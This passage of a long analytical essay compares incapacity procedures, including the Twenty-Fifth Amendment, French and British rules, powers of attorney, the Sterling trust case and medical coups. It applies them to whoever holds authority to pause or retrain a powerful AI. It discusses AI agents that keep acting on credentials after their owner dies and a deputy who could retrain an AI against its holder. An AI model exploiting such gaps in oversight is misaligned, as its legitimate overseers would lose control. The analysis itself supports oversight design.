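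Like the functional test for a holder, these explanations focus on what the president can do, not which disease he has. They also cover short absences. Bayh observed that a president unconscious for only 30 minutes while missiles approached would be disabled, with severe consequences. The formula for the longest tolerable absence uses the same reasoning.

The Congressional Research Service's *The Twenty-Fifth Amendment and Presidential Inability, Part 7* (2024) cites a commentator who says the drafters clearly did not mean "inability" to include unpopularity, incompetence, impeachable conduct, poor judgement or laziness. The amendment does not list these exclusions, however, and courts usually leave such questions to the other branches of government. In practice, "inability" may mean whatever the vice president, the department heads and two-thirds of Congress will accept. The drafters relied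 on the number and variety of these people to prevent abuse, so a plan in which only two or three people decide would need a tighter definition.

### The vice president as gatekeeper

Section 4 of the Twenty-Fifth Amendment cannot be invoked without the vice president. Even if all 15 department heads agreed that the president was in a coma, they could only ask the vice president to act. The drafters chose the vice president because he would succeed the president anyway, usually belonged to the same party, and would know about both the president's health and the pending decisions. They added the department heads so that he could not take power alone.

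The obvious danger is a conflict of interest, because the vice president must agree to a finding of incapacity and would gain power from it. Joel Goldstein, a scholar of the vice presidency, argues that this conflict makes vice presidents timid, because an ambitious one would damage his future by seeming to push the president aside. Arthur's behaviour in 1881 supports this argument. Executive Functions is more concerned about bargains, such as a vice president protecting an unfit president in return for support at the next election. Both timidity and bargains lead to incapacity going undeclared. Sunstein thinks the drafters of Section 4 seem to have overlooked how loyal a vice president and Cabinet usually are, and how much they would risk personally by even considering its use. He adds that removing the vice president's veto would also endanger national stability.

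Section 4 requires the vice president to act, so nobody can start it if the vice presidency is vacant or the vice president is also in a coma. Scholars have suggested that Congress let the next person in line act in such a case, but the amendment does not provide for this.

### Why nobody has used Section 4

Officials have considered using Section 4 several times, including after a gunman shot President Reagan on 30 March 1981. Reagan was unconscious under general anaesthetic for part of that afternoon while surgeons operated on him, and nobody was acting in his place. Vice President George H. W. Bush was on his way back from Texas. Fred Fielding, the White House counsel, briefed the Cabinet from a draft emergency manual he had begun preparing for such an event. Three of Reagan's aides discussed Section 4 at the hospital but dropped the idea when they learned he was stable. Feerick concludes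 that a handful of officials settled the matter without the formal action the amendment provides for.

In 1987 an aide wrote a memorandum to Howard Baker, Reagan's new chief of staff, describing the president as "inattentive and inept" and suggesting that Section 4 of the Twenty-fifth Amendment might apply. Baker met Reagan, found him alert and dismissed the idea. After a crowd of President Donald Trump's supporters stormed the Capitol on 6 January 2021, members of the House called on Vice President Mike Pence to invoke Section 4. He refused, saying the amendment was for incapacity or disability. According to Just Security, Betsy DeVos, the education secretary, was the only department head reported to have supported the idea.

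The section is hard to judge from this record. No president since 1967 has spent weeks in a coma, so the case the drafters designed it for has not arisen. The procedure may have deterred abuse, or it may be too difficult to start, even for a president as incapacitated as Wilson. The events of 1981 are some evidence that it is too difficult, but that emergency lasted only hours.

### The 2026 debate

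Calls to use Section 4 grew louder in April 2026, after Trump threatened on social media to bomb power plants and bridges in Iran. Several Democrats in Congress said that the vice president, JD Vance, and the Cabinet should consider removing Trump's powers. The White House replied that Trump was working tirelessly on the agenda people had elected him to carry out. Republicans had also called for Section 4 to be used against Biden in 2024, after a prosecutor described his memory as poor and he performed badly in a televised debate.

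The same month, Jamie Raskin, a Democratic representative from Maryland, introduced a bill to create the "other body" that the amendment lets Congress substitute for the Cabinet. His office's announcement, *Ranking Member Raskin Introduces Legislation Establishing Independent Commission on Presidential Capacity*, describes a permanent commission of 17 members, including four physicians and four psychiatrists. The announcement's count of the remaining seats does not add up to 17, but Cervantes's count in *Democrats float 25th Amendment commission for Trump* does. Each party's leaders in Congress would choose half of the first 16 members, eight of whom would be former senior officials, and those 16 would choose a chair. Serving politicians, federal employees and members of the armed forces could not sit on the commission. Congress could order it to examine the president, but a finding of incapacity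 would still need Vance's agreement.

Raskin had proposed an 11-member version in 2017. His bill gave the commission 72 hours to examine the president and another 72 to report, and required it to consider any refusal to be examined. A rule for a holder needs a similar provision, because otherwise she could block a finding by refusing an examination. A rival bill that year would have appointed all living former presidents and vice presidents, except any removed by impeachment. They have relevant experience, but some may have lost an election to the president they would be judging.

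A separate body would help with the loyalty problem, since the president could not dismiss its members. But some scholars object that outsiders should not judge the head of the executive branch, and one warned that conflicting medical reports might make it harder for a vice president to act. Raskin's office expects the vice president to be able to act with either the Cabinet or the commission. That would reduce the chance of overlooking a real incapacity, but increase the chance of wrongly finding a president unable to serve, because a vice president whom the Cabinet had refused could then try the commission. During the drafting of the amendment, Senator Jacob Javits noted that Congress could give such a body exclusive authority, which would prevent the vice president from trying both.

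Timing is the larger obstacle, because Congress has to create the body by law, which the president can veto, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both Houses. Executive Functions recommends passing a bipartisan law when no particular president's fitness is in question, because members who waited for a dispute would have at most three weeks to write one. Likewise, a holder should choose her assessors while she is well and has no reason to suspect them.

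Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House and 54 in the Senate in the November 2026 elections, according to The National Law Review's *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026). They would still need up to 40 Republican representatives and 13 Republican senators to sustain a finding that Trump cannot serve. They also cannot begin the process or compel Vance to do so, as IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump and the 25th Amendment* (2026) notes. The Irish Times' *Democrats pledge to expose ‘absolute avalanche of corruption’ under Donald Trump* (2026) reports that Raskin, who expects to chair the House judiciary committee, told reporters after the election that his priority was investigating corruption.

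### Conduct and capacity

Many lawyers object to using Section 4 to judge a president's conduct, because it concerns his capacity. Michael Gerhardt, a law professor at the University of North Carolina, told Jacobson and Sherman that the amendment "is not a remedy for misconduct". Sunstein draws the same line and leaves serious misconduct to impeachment. The announcement of Raskin's bill shows why they worry. It describes the commission as an answer to a medical crisis, but its complaints about Trump include violating Congress's war powers and insulting the Pope, which are objections to his conduct rather than evidence of incapacity.

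Conduct can still be evidence of incapacity, and sometimes it is the only evidence. Nobody can compel a president to take a medical test, and Wilson's doctor would not have reported the result. Just Security compares three readings of "unable". The narrowest requires a diagnosis. The broadest lets the officials declare any president they want to remove "unable", which would turn Section 4 into a vote of no confidence. The Yale clinic prefers a middle reading, in which officials may infer a medical inability from a documented pattern of erratic decisions or incoherence if they consult doctors who know the president's condition. A single bad episode or slowing down with age would probably not be enough. The clinic also accepts a few nonmedical causes, such as kidnapping.

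The middle reading is the most useful for an AI's holder because she leaves a record of every order she gives. An engineer could use it to show that she had approved and cancelled the same retraining run four times in a week without remembering it. But a rival can pick four strange orders out of ten thousand sensible ones. The assessors should therefore see the complete record, or a sample they have chosen themselves, and ask her to explain the orders before they conclude anything. A foolish order that she can explain is a matter of conduct, but her capacity is in doubt if she no longer knows that she gave it.

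### France and the United Kingdom

Article 7 of the French constitution has a court decide whether the president is incapacitated. The government must first ask the court, the Constitutional Council, which also rules on whether laws are constitutional. The Council decides by an absolute majority of its members, so an absent member in effect counts as a vote against. If it finds the president incapacitated, the president of the Senate exercises most of the president's powers. If the Council declares the incapacity permanent, France elects a new president, normally 20 to 35 days later.

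Article 7 of the French constitution separates three roles that the American vice president partly combines. The government starts the process, the Constitutional Council decides whether the president is incapacitated, and the president of the Senate takes over. The separation is incomplete, because the president of the Senate appoints three of the Council's nine appointed members and the president of the republic appoints another three. The government is also as likely as an American Cabinet to be loyal to the president. Georges Pompidou died in office in April 1974 after a long illness, and his ministers had never asked the Council for a finding of incapacity. Article 7 also lacks a procedure for a president who recovers from a temporary incapacity or disputes the finding.

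Under the United Kingdom's Regency Act 1937, any three of five people can declare in writing that the monarch is incapable "by reason of infirmity of mind or body". The five are the monarch's spouse, the Lord Chancellor, the Speaker of the House of Commons, the Lord Chief Justice and the Master of the Rolls, who is another senior judge. They must base the declaration partly on evidence from physicians. A regent, normally the next adult in line to the throne, then acts in the monarch's name until a similar declaration ends the regency.

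The Act has a separate ground for a monarch who is "for some definite cause not available". It does not require medical evidence for this ground, because such evidence would be useless if the monarch were a healthy prisoner abroad. The five must still be satisfied that there is a definite cause, and unexplained silence would presumably not be enough. This ground would cover the kidnapped warehouse owner once her staff knew about the kidnapping, but not the owner who had stopped checking in without explanation.

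| | US, Section 4 | France, Article 7 | UK, Regency Act 1937 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Initiator** | Vice president, with most of the Cabinet or another body set up by law | The government | Any three of five named people |
| **Decider** | The same officials, then Congress if the president objects | Constitutional Council | The same three or more |
| **Evidence** | None specified | None specified | Physicians' evidence of infirmity, or evidence of a definite cause of absence |
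| **Threshold** | Vice president and 8 of 15 department heads, then two-thirds of both Houses | Absolute majority of the Council's members | Three of five |
| **Power during a dispute** | Vice president, on the more sensible reading | President until the Council rules, then the president of the Senate | Regent, until a similar declaration of recovery |

The British threshold of three signatures out of five looks low next to the American one, but a false finding of incapacity would do limited harm to British government because the monarch acts almost entirely on the advice of ministers. A false finding against an American president would transfer command of the armed forces. The person who controls a powerful AI is closer to the president, so three signatures out of five might be enough to pause the AI but would be too few to let a stand-in retrain it.

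### What an AI's holder could borrow

The British list of five is a good model for choosing who decides. Nobody on it would normally become regent, and the group can act with two members missing. If each of five people independently has a 5% chance of being out of reach when the holder falls ill, the chance that fewer than three are available is about 0.1%, compared with 5% for a single gatekeeper. Four of the five also hold offices that somebody else will fill if they die, whereas a plan that lists the owner's doctor by name fails if that doctor dies first.

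Section 3 is also easy to copy. It needs only a holder who announces her absence in advance and a system that lets her back in, without involving a court or legislature. Judging by its record, people seem willing to use a handover when they are sure of getting their authority back. The written declarations could also be copied and improved. A computer could check that eight of fifteen people had signed with their own keys and refuse to act on seven, though it could not check whether their reasons were honest.

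When two people dispute who is in charge of an AI, it can usually pause and obey neither. Somebody has to be president at every moment, so the American amendment has to choose between two people while the dispute lasts. Pausing removes most of the difficulty about the four days, as long as the owner has made a pause safe for anyone who depends on the system. Pausing also matters because constitutional procedures are slow. Without correction, the fast AI in the earlier example makes about one permanent mistake an hour, or about 648 over the 27 days that Section 4 allows.

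The two-thirds vote is much harder to adapt to a company. Anyone who wanted to keep an American president out of power would have to persuade at least 357 elected politicians, if all of them voted, and these politicians answer to different voters, who could punish them for it later. On a company board of seven, two-thirds means five directors, who don't answer to different voters. A rival might bribe or deceive five people. A holder who had appointed the directors herself might find it easy to keep three of them loyal after she had become incapable, which would be enough to block the vote.

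The later stages of the French procedure have the same kind of support, because an election can give a permanent successor authority that neither the old president nor the stand-in could give. An AI project has no electorate, so the holder has to settle the permanent succession in advance or leave it to company and estate law.

The American drafters admitted that their procedure would work only if officials acted in good faith and the public expected them to. Eisenhower's illnesses were front-page news. A vice president who made a false declaration today would have to defend it to reporters almost immediately, but the deputy in a secret AI project might never have to defend one to anyone. The American declarations go to the Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore, who do not work for the vice president. A private plan could likewise require the deciders to send their declaration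 to a regulator or an outside law firm before the AI accepts it, so that at least one person outside the project knows who is now in charge.

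## Incapacity clauses in private law and company charters

Private owners cannot call on a cabinet or a legislature, so they use powers of attorney, trusts and company charters to name someone to act for them. The owner of an AI will probably start from the same documents. Lawyers wrote these for people who give orders to other people, and the first difficulty is deciding when those orders stop being valid.

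### When an agent's authority ends

In law, an agent is someone authorised to act for another person, called the principal. For example, a broker may buy stock for a warehouse owner. If the owner dies on Monday and the broker, who hasn't heard, signs a contract in her name on Tuesday, the contract is void under the traditional rule because her death ended his authority at once. LibreTexts' *Termination of Agency Relationship* sets out this rule. *Does the Agency Die When the Principal Becomes Mentally Incapacitated?* describes the same common-law rule for a principal who permanently loses her mental capacity, which also applied whether or not anyone knew.

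Ending an agent's authority as soon as the principal dies or loses capacity is hard on people who did nothing wrong, especially when nobody can say on which day a principal with dementia lost capacity. Later rules therefore depend on notice. California's Civil Code, as FindLaw reproduces it, still ends most agents' authority on the principal's death or incapacity, but a good-faith transaction binds the principal and her heirs if the person dealing with the agent did not actually know of the death or incapacity. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, also protects the agent. Under section 3.07, the principal's death ends the authority she gave only when the agent has notice of the death. Under section 3.08, her incapacity ends it only when the agent has notice that the incapacity is permanent or that a court has found her incapable.

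California has a special rule for soldiers and federal employees who are officially missing. The 2010 text on Justia treats people as unaware of the missing person's death until they receive notice that the responsible official has determined it. Until then, the family can keep using a power of attorney that the missing person signed before leaving.

A notice rule would let an AI keep working under its last instructions until it received a valid notice. Somebody who profits from the AI could therefore keep the notice from it. A human broker would hear of the death from colleagues or read an obituary, but an AI may receive information through only a few channels. In *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, Hu and Fangting (2026) imagine AI agents that earn money on a blockchain and pay for their own computing. When the owner dies, the wallet can still make payments and no key expires, so the software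 receives no signal to stop. The paper is openly speculative, but an ordinary automated account with stored passwords has the same fault. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls this "authority persistence", meaning that an agent keeps its credentials or permission after the original interaction has ended.

Noam Kolt reports in *Governing AI Agents* (2025) an apparent consensus that an AI is not an agent in the legal sense, although he finds agency law useful for analysing the problems that AI agents cause. The warehouse AI is presumably a tool that passes to the owner's executor, who would also have to deal with whatever it ordered after she died. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib propose companies that AIs would run and identifiable humans would own, with a digital certificate required for every act. If the owner of such a company died, her shares would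 go to her heirs, but the AI manager would still have a working certificate.

Desai and Riedl's *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) cites the Restatement's comment that control "presupposes that the principal retains the capacity throughout the relationship" to assess the agent, instruct it and revoke its authority. A holder in a coma can do none of this, which is a respectable argument from agency law for Harms's rule that Cora should stop.

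Agency of necessity is a narrow exception and, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes, does not need the principal's consent. In the classic case, a ship's master sells a rotting cargo because he cannot reach its owner. Keeping vaccines cold until staff arrive would be comparable, but placing next month's orders would not.

### Durable and springing powers of attorney

A power of attorney is a document in which a principal appoints an agent. An ordinary power used to lapse when the principal lost capacity, which was when her family needed it. A durable power survives her incapacity but not her death. Under the Uniform Power of Attorney Act of 2006, a model law for American states, a power is durable unless it provides otherwise, and the agent can normally use it from the day the principal signs.

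A springing power of attorney takes effect only when a stated event happens, usually the principal's incapacity. It suits a principal who doesn't want her deputy acting for her while she is well, but somebody has to establish that the event has happened.

Section 109 of the Uniform Act lets the principal name one or more people, who need not be doctors, to decide in writing whether she is incapacitated. If she named nobody, or the people she named can't or won't decide, a physician may certify that she is unable to manage her property because of an impairment. The Act also treats her as incapacitated if she cannot manage it because she is missing, detained, or abroad and unable to return, which would cover the kidnapped warehouse owner. In those cases a lawyer, a judge or an appropriate government official may certify the incapacity.

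To activate the power, the deputy needs medical evidence from the incapacitated person's doctor, but the doctor normally needs her consent to release it, which she can no longer give. Section 109 allows the person she chose as decider to obtain her health information, but the doctor still has to cooperate. Heritage Law, a law firm, warns that some doctors hesitate to sign without a thorough evaluation, and that a loosely worded request can put more medical detail on file than necessary. It recommends asking for a short conclusion about her ability to manage her finances, and accepting one from any licensed physician if her own is unavailable.

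*Incapacity Standards in Trusts and Powers of Attorney* discourages requiring two doctors to certify incapacity. It describes a client whose document called for two physicians licensed in the state where he lived when he signed it. He had been gone from that state for a year or more and could no longer sign a new document, so his lawyers had to go to court. A holder who names "my doctor in Boston" and then moves to Texas could leave her deputy with the same problem.

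An AI's owner can give a deputy a working key today, as with a durable power of attorney, or have a computer release the key once the right people have signed, as with a springing power. The owner can also use both, with a durable key that only pauses the AI and springing keys for anything stronger.

An incapacity clause also needs a rule for a principal who objects. New York's statute, published by the New York State Senate, requires an agent to obey a revocation despite the principal's "actual or perceived incapacity", unless the principal is under a court-ordered guardianship. An AI could follow the same rule for an order to stop, since stopping usually does little harm, even if the person who ordered it is confused. The 2011 text of Florida's statute, published by the Florida Senate, suspended the agent's authority as soon as anybody asked a court to rule on the principal's incapacity,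 with an exception for emergencies. This keeps a dishonest agent from emptying the accounts before the hearing, but it also lets anyone who can pay the court fee suspend an honest agent.

### *Sterling v. Sterling*

Donald and Rochelle Sterling created a family trust in 1998 and were its trustees. The trust owned the Los Angeles Clippers, a professional basketball team, and property worth about $2.5 billion. The California Court of Appeal's *Sterling v. Sterling* (2015) quotes the trust's incapacity clause. A trustee lost the post if two licensed physicians examined him and certified in writing that he was incapacitated. Both physicians had to assess capacity as a regular part of their practice, and neither could be related to a trustee or beneficiary.

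In April 2014 a recording of Donald making racist remarks became public. The National Basketball Association (NBA) fined him $2.5 million, banned him for life and moved to end the couple's ownership of the team. Sponsors threatened to leave, and the interim chief executive feared a "death spiral" in which the coach, players, fans and broadcasters would leave too. On 22 May Donald authorised Rochelle in writing to negotiate a sale. Steven Ballmer offered $2 billion, $400 million more than the next bid and well above her banker's valuation of $1 billion to $1.3 billion. Donald agreed to the offer on 28 May and congratulated her, but then refused to sign the papers and promised to sue.

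Rochelle had two doctors examine him. Meril Platzer, a neurologist, saw him on 19 May. He could not spell "world" backwards, and he could not subtract seven from 93 after subtracting it from 100. She diagnosed Alzheimer's disease, which a brain scan supported, and thought he had had it for at least three years. James Spar, a geriatric psychiatrist, found results consistent with early Alzheimer's or another brain disease. Both concluded that he could no longer serve as trustee, and Rochelle removed him under the clause. On 9 June he announced that he was revoking the whole trust, and on 11 June she asked the probate court to confirm his removal and the sale.

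The judge heard evidence over eight days in July and found for Rochelle. California's test is functional, so a diagnosis was not enough and the doctors had to connect Donald's impairments to the work of a trustee. The appeal court thought the connection was clear, because poor memory, judgement and impulse control matter a great deal to someone managing about 150 apartment buildings and $480 million of debt. The judge also found that Donald had taken part in the examinations willingly, that the doctors had no duty to warn him of the legal consequences, and that there was no credible evidence that Rochelle had a secret plan to remove him. Revoking the trust did not block the sale, because a trustee keeps the powers needed to wind up a trust after it ends.

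The judge used a statute that allows immediate action when there is a risk of imminent loss, so that an appeal would not delay the sale. Whatever a trustee does under such an order stays valid even if the appeal succeeds. Ballmer bought the team on 12 August 2014. When the California Court of Appeal rejected Donald's challenge fifteen months later, it noted that he would not have got the team back even if he had won.

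### Two readings of the Sterling clause

On one reading, the clause worked as intended. Two specialists with no family ties found real impairments, a judge tested their evidence in open court, and the trust received a price that astonished its own banker. O'Grady, a trusts lawyer writing for the San Francisco bar association, concludes that a trustee must act for an owner who can no longer act, even against the owner's wishes.

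The other reading depends on who used the clause and when. Rochelle arranged the examinations and became sole trustee as a result of them. Donald approved the sale on 28 May, nine days after Platzer examined him and, by her account, years into his illness. Yet Rochelle accepted his agreement and removed him only after he refused to sign. The appeal court counted his congratulations as evidence that the sale was in his interest. The Journal of Accountancy asks whether someone with a financial stake should be able to overrule the person who set up the trust, and whether an estranged spouse should be sole trustee. For powers of attorney, New Hampshire's statute, as published by the New Hampshire General Court, normally ends a spouse's role as agent once someone files for divorce.

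Both readings can be true. The medical evidence of Donald's incapacity was strong, but the clause still let someone with a stake in the outcome decide when to seek it. An AI's staff could easily fall into doing the same with the holder of the power to correct it, accepting her approvals without question but calling the doctors when she orders a shutdown.

The clause also did not settle who picks the doctors, which matters more than how many are required. Suppose each doctor has a 5% chance of wrongly certifying a healthy holder, independently of the others. If the holder has named two doctors in advance, the chance that both are wrong is 0.25%. If a rival can approach ten doctors and use any two who agree with him, the chance that he finds two who are wrong is about 8.6%. There is no evidence that Rochelle did this. Requiring an examination in person helps, because the holder would notice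 being examined by several doctors.

The trust quoted in Justia's *In the Matter of the David and Joan Traitel Family Trust* (2022), a Delaware case, has a fuller clause. It required three neuropsychologists to certify one spouse's incapacity. The other spouse had a say in choosing them, and if that spouse could not, the couple's competent adult descendants chose by majority vote. This leaves no gap in who chooses, although descendants often inherit and so may have a stake in the result. A sample clause in Law Insider's *Definition of Incapacitated Sample Clauses* is much worse for this purpose. If there is no other trustee, it lets the designated successor decide that the trustee is incapacitated, relying on the opinion of the trustee's own doctor. An AI's holder who copied this clause would let her successor decide when to take over from her.

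### A father who could not hire a lawyer

George S., another Californian, had more trouble fighting his removal than Donald Sterling, who could pay lawyers. Under George's trust, a doctor who had examined him could declare him incapacitated under penalty of perjury, and he had the right to dispute the declaration in court. In February 2023 his daughter Susannah, the named successor, obtained letters about his incapacity and replaced him as trustee. The following year he asked his other daughter, Gabriella, to introduce him to a lawyer.

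The lawyer met George alone, judged that he understood what he was doing and agreed to represent him. When she asked for her fee, Susannah refused to pay and applied for a restraining order against her under a law that protects old people from abuse. The court granted it, and an appeal court upheld it in 2025 without requiring a prior ruling on whether George was competent. Nobody presented George's testimony. *When Capacity Becomes a Catch-22* (Scharre, Busch and Lamping, 2026) points out that a person in his position may need a lawyer to challenge the finding of incapacity but be unable to hire one because of that finding. His successor can use the trust's money to oppose him.

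The facts are disputed. George had a dementia diagnosis, and the trial judge found him vulnerable to undue influence, so Susannah may have been protecting him. But a healthy person would face the same obstacle. An AI's holder can avoid it by hiring a lawyer while nobody doubts her capacity, paying in advance from an account her deputy can't touch, and stating in the plan that the lawyer may see her alone. She should also specify then what will count as proof that she has recovered. In the California Court of Appeal's *Rands v. Rands* (2009), two doctors certified that a man had lost his capacity, and a year later two others certified that he had it, but the court held that the later certificates were insufficient under the trust.

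### Death and disability in founders' charters

If a founder owns 10% of a company's shares, and each of his shares carries ten votes while every other share carries one, he has 100 of every 190 votes, or about 53%. Some charters convert his shares into ordinary one-vote shares when he dies or becomes disabled. His share of the votes then drops to 10%, and control passes to the other shareholders instead of his heirs. While he is alive, whether his shares convert depends on what counts as disability.

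CapEdge reproduces a full definition of disability from a 2021 filing by the drug developer Nuvation Bio. The founder is disabled if he cannot "engage in any substantial gainful activity" because of a physical or mental impairment that doctors can identify. It must be an impairment that will probably kill him, or that has lasted or will probably last at least twelve months. The board decides whether he is disabled, using the medical evidence it considers relevant.

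This clause lets the directors decide what evidence of incapacity to use, without naming a doctor or requiring an examination. The founder has no say in that decision even when he is well, so the clause doesn't need to settle who would pick a doctor if he couldn't. The directors can act on a forecast that the incapacity will last twelve months, rather than waiting for the year to pass. This makes the clause quick to use, but the forecast may be unreliable in the first weeks after a stroke.

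The test of incapacity is also poorly suited to deciding whether a founder should keep control. It closely follows the American test for disability benefits, which is based on whether a person can earn a living. A founder whose dementia prevents him from following a board paper might still manage simple paid work and so keep his votes, while one too ill for any job would lose them even if he could still decide how to vote. The definition also excludes healthy hostages and people whom doctors expect to wake from a coma after six months. The directors may be reluctant to use the test anyway, because a founder with enough votes chose them and can replace them if he hears what they are planning.

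The charter of Alphabet (2022), Google's parent company, has more careful terms for death. Its Class B shares carry ten votes each and become one-vote shares when their owner dies. The two founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have an exception. Each may arrange for the other to vote his shares, without owning them, for up to nine months after his death. If the second founder also dies in that time, a trustee he named and the board approved can vote the first founder's shares for the rest of the nine months, and the second founder's shares for nine months from his own death. If they die together, a trustee they chose and the board approved can vote both holdings for nine months.

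The company has nine months to adjust, and no successor can extend that period. By contrast, Musk's extra votes at SpaceX could pass to his heirs or trustees with no end date.

Alphabet's conversion rules do not list disability, but incapacity might still end a founder's extra votes indirectly. If he keeps Class B shares in a trust that benefits other people, the shares convert as soon as he no longer has exclusive control over how to vote them. If that trust had a clause like the Sterlings', two doctors' letters would remove him as trustee, and the shares would apparently become one-vote shares automatically. Under the charter, the company secretary's decision on whether a transfer has caused a conversion is conclusive. The charter has no procedure for giving the votes back if the founder recovers.

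### Private clauses as a template for an AI's holder

The owner of an AI company can use these documents, with few changes, to arrange legal control of the company. She should name the doctors and their replacements, and no one who would gain power if she were found incapacitated should choose them. She should give a temporary successor a fixed end date, as Alphabet does. She should also copy a notice rule and name a person whose duty is to tell the AI.

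This process is too slow for a fast AI. The *Sterling* case moved quickly for a court, but 47 days passed between Rochelle's petition and the end of the hearing. In that time, the fast AI in the earlier example could make 1,128 permanent mistakes. A company can keep running for that long under its existing managers, but the AI would have to stay paused or under narrow limits until the doctors and the judge had finished.

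The Clippers were losing value while everyone waited, so a pause would not have protected the team. A stand-in for the person who can correct an AI may likewise argue for retraining it immediately, perhaps because a competitor is catching up or a fault is spreading. The holder of that authority can ask in her plan for a judge to hear the argument first, but she should expect the judge's decision to be final in practice. If the stand-in retrains the AI to reject her, winning an appeal may help her no more than it would have helped Donald Sterling.

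All of these clauses also depend on people obeying the court. Ballmer could safely pay $2 billion because the NBA and the banks would accept a judge's ruling about who could sell. A judge can order a deputy to hand back a key and jail him if he refuses, but an AI that accepts only the key will still obey any instructions he manages to send from jail. In Hu and Fangting's story, the heirs have a death certificate, a will and a court order, but no address at which to serve these documents. A holder can prevent this only while she is still in charge, by having engineers build in a way for the court or the lawyer to pause the system.

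## Claims of incapacity as a way to seize control

Constitutions and trusts have procedures for replacing people who can no longer act. Ambitious people have also used or imitated these procedures to take power from leaders who were well or whose condition was in doubt. Three cases, from Bavaria, Tunisia and the Soviet Union, show how this works and how much truth a claim of incapacity may contain.

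### Ludwig II of Bavaria, 1886

Ludwig II became king of Bavaria in 1864, at 18, and borrowed heavily to build castles. By autumn 1885 his ministers were planning to remove him. He had stopped meeting them, his creditors were threatening to sue, and the press was scandalised that he had transferred cavalry soldiers to his household as valets. The ministers tried and failed to persuade him to spend less or to abdicate.

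The claim that King Ludwig II of Bavaria was insane came from his prime minister, Johann von Lutz, and his uncle, Prince Luitpold. From March 1886 the psychiatrist Bernhard von Gudden collected witness statements on Lutz's behalf. On 7 June, at Luitpold's request, Gudden and three other psychiatrists gave a written diagnosis of "paranoia (madness)", which would now most likely mean schizophrenia. None of them had examined the king for the purpose. Steinberg and Falkai (2020), in *Was King Ludwig II of Bavaria misdiagnosed by Gudden and his colleagues?*, explain that nobody involved could imagine examining a monarch. The four doctors relied instead on sworn statements, many from servants. Their agreement was therefore weaker evidence than four separate examinations would have been, since they all depended on evidence that Gudden had gathered for the prime minister.

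On the night of 12 June, a commission led by Gudden took Ludwig into custody at Neuschwanstein, and Gudden then talked with him for almost four hours. Gudden concluded that the conversation confirmed every symptom in the report, but he had already signed the diagnosis and detained the king based on it, so any other conclusion would have been very awkward. The next day both men died in Lake Starnberg. Luitpold governed as regent until 1912 because Ludwig's brother Otto, the next king, was also mentally ill.

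The diagnosis may well have been right. Witnesses said that Ludwig dined in the snow with imaginary guests, assaulted more than 30 servants and ordered a bank robbery to pay for his buildings. Steinberg and Falkai conclude that the doctors were correct by the standards of their day. They are sympathetic judges, since they work at the Munich university where Gudden was professor. Another psychiatrist, Heinz Häfner, thought that Ludwig had a mania for building and a fear of company but no psychosis. He hinted that Gudden had been willing to oblige the authorities, and argued that servants could not give reliable evidence about their master. Steinberg and Falkai reply that a witness's credibility doesn't depend on social rank. That is a fair answer, but even under oath, the servants may have worried about who would employ them next.

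The government had ignored similar evidence two years earlier. In February 1884 a young doctor, Franz Carl Gerster, spent four hours with Ludwig one night while treating his teeth, and noticed delusions and apparent hallucinations. When he told the authorities, they answered that everyone regarded his suspicion as high treason. Bavaria therefore failed to recognize the king's incapacity for at least two years. It acted when the ministers had their own reasons to want him gone.

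### Habib Bourguiba of Tunisia, 1987

In October 1987, after 30 years as president of Tunisia, Habib Bourguiba appointed a general, Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, as prime minister, and five weeks later Ben Ali replaced him as president.

On the night of 6 November, seven doctors signed a report saying that Bourguiba was mentally incapable of governing. According to the French journalists Nicolas Beau and Jean-Pierre Tuquoi, Ben Ali had summoned them to the interior ministry rather than to the president's bedside. When one doctor protested that he hadn't seen Bourguiba for two years, Ben Ali told him it didn't matter and to sign. Ben Ali then invoked Article 57 of the constitution and took over as president and commander of the army.

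One of the seven, the cardiologist Mohamed Gueddiche, was Bourguiba's own doctor, so he presumably knew the patient. He was also a military officer, and he later became Ben Ali's personal physician.

This claim also had some truth. Bourguiba was officially 84. He had fallen asleep while receiving a foreign visitor, dismissed a minister the day after appointing him, and agreed to a cabinet reshuffle, then changed his mind within hours. He had also demanded new trials for 15 suspected Islamists and wanted all but three of them hanged by the following weekend. Some of his longtime supporters feared he was no longer thinking rationally, and one human rights activist believed the executions would have started a civil war.

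Fulvio Martini, a former head of Italian military intelligence, later said that Italy had helped arrange a "medical coup" because it wanted the change to be as invisible as possible. Bettino Craxi, who had been Italy's prime minister when the contacts began, denied any Italian involvement. In his first broadcast, Ben Ali declared that Tunisians should no longer accept presidents for life. Bourguiba lived until 2000, and Ben Ali stayed in power for 23 years, until a revolution removed him.

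### Mikhail Gorbachev, August 1991

In August 1991, the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, was on holiday in Crimea, two days from signing a treaty that would have given the Soviet republics much more power. The head of the KGB, Vladimir Kryuchkov, had a further reason to act, because his agents had bugged a conversation in which Gorbachev agreed to dismiss him and several other senior officials.

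On the afternoon of 18 August a delegation arrived uninvited at Gorbachev's villa. In *Августовский путч* (1991), his account of the coup, he recalled picking up one telephone after another and finding them all dead. The visitors told him to declare a state of emergency or hand his powers to the vice president, Gennady Yanayev. One of them suggested that he rest while they did the "dirty work", after which he could return to Moscow. He refused, and they left him under guard.

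The plotters only then settled on illness as the official reason for replacing Gorbachev. Yanayev objected that nobody had any evidence of a medical problem, but the others pressed him, and shortly before midnight he signed a decree that made him acting president. At a press conference the next day, a journalist asked what disease Gorbachev had. Yanayev said Gorbachev was "very tired after these many years", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Yanayev Answers Queries About State of Emergency* (1991). Another journalist asked for Yanayev's word of honour that Gorbachev would go on feeling better.

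The plotters promised a medical report but never published one. Two doctors later gave Gorbachev a note describing the certificate that officials had demanded from them before the press conference. It was to state that he had suffered a disturbance of the blood supply to his brain on 16 August, was confined to bed and could not understand what was going on. The officials had told the doctors that Gorbachev was in danger of arrest and that a more serious diagnosis would save him, so an honest doctor might have signed to protect him.

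At the villa, Gorbachev's own doctor wrote several copies of his opinion on the president's health. Gorbachev recorded a statement on videotape, and his family looked for a way to smuggle it out. The plotters had promised proof that he was ill, and he concluded from the press conference that they now had a reason to make him ill. Tolz and Teague (1991), in *USSR--GORBACHEV GIVES PRESS CONFERENCE*, reported after his return that his bodyguards, 32 of whom stayed loyal, had stopped accepting food from outside and rigged up aerials so that he could hear foreign radio.

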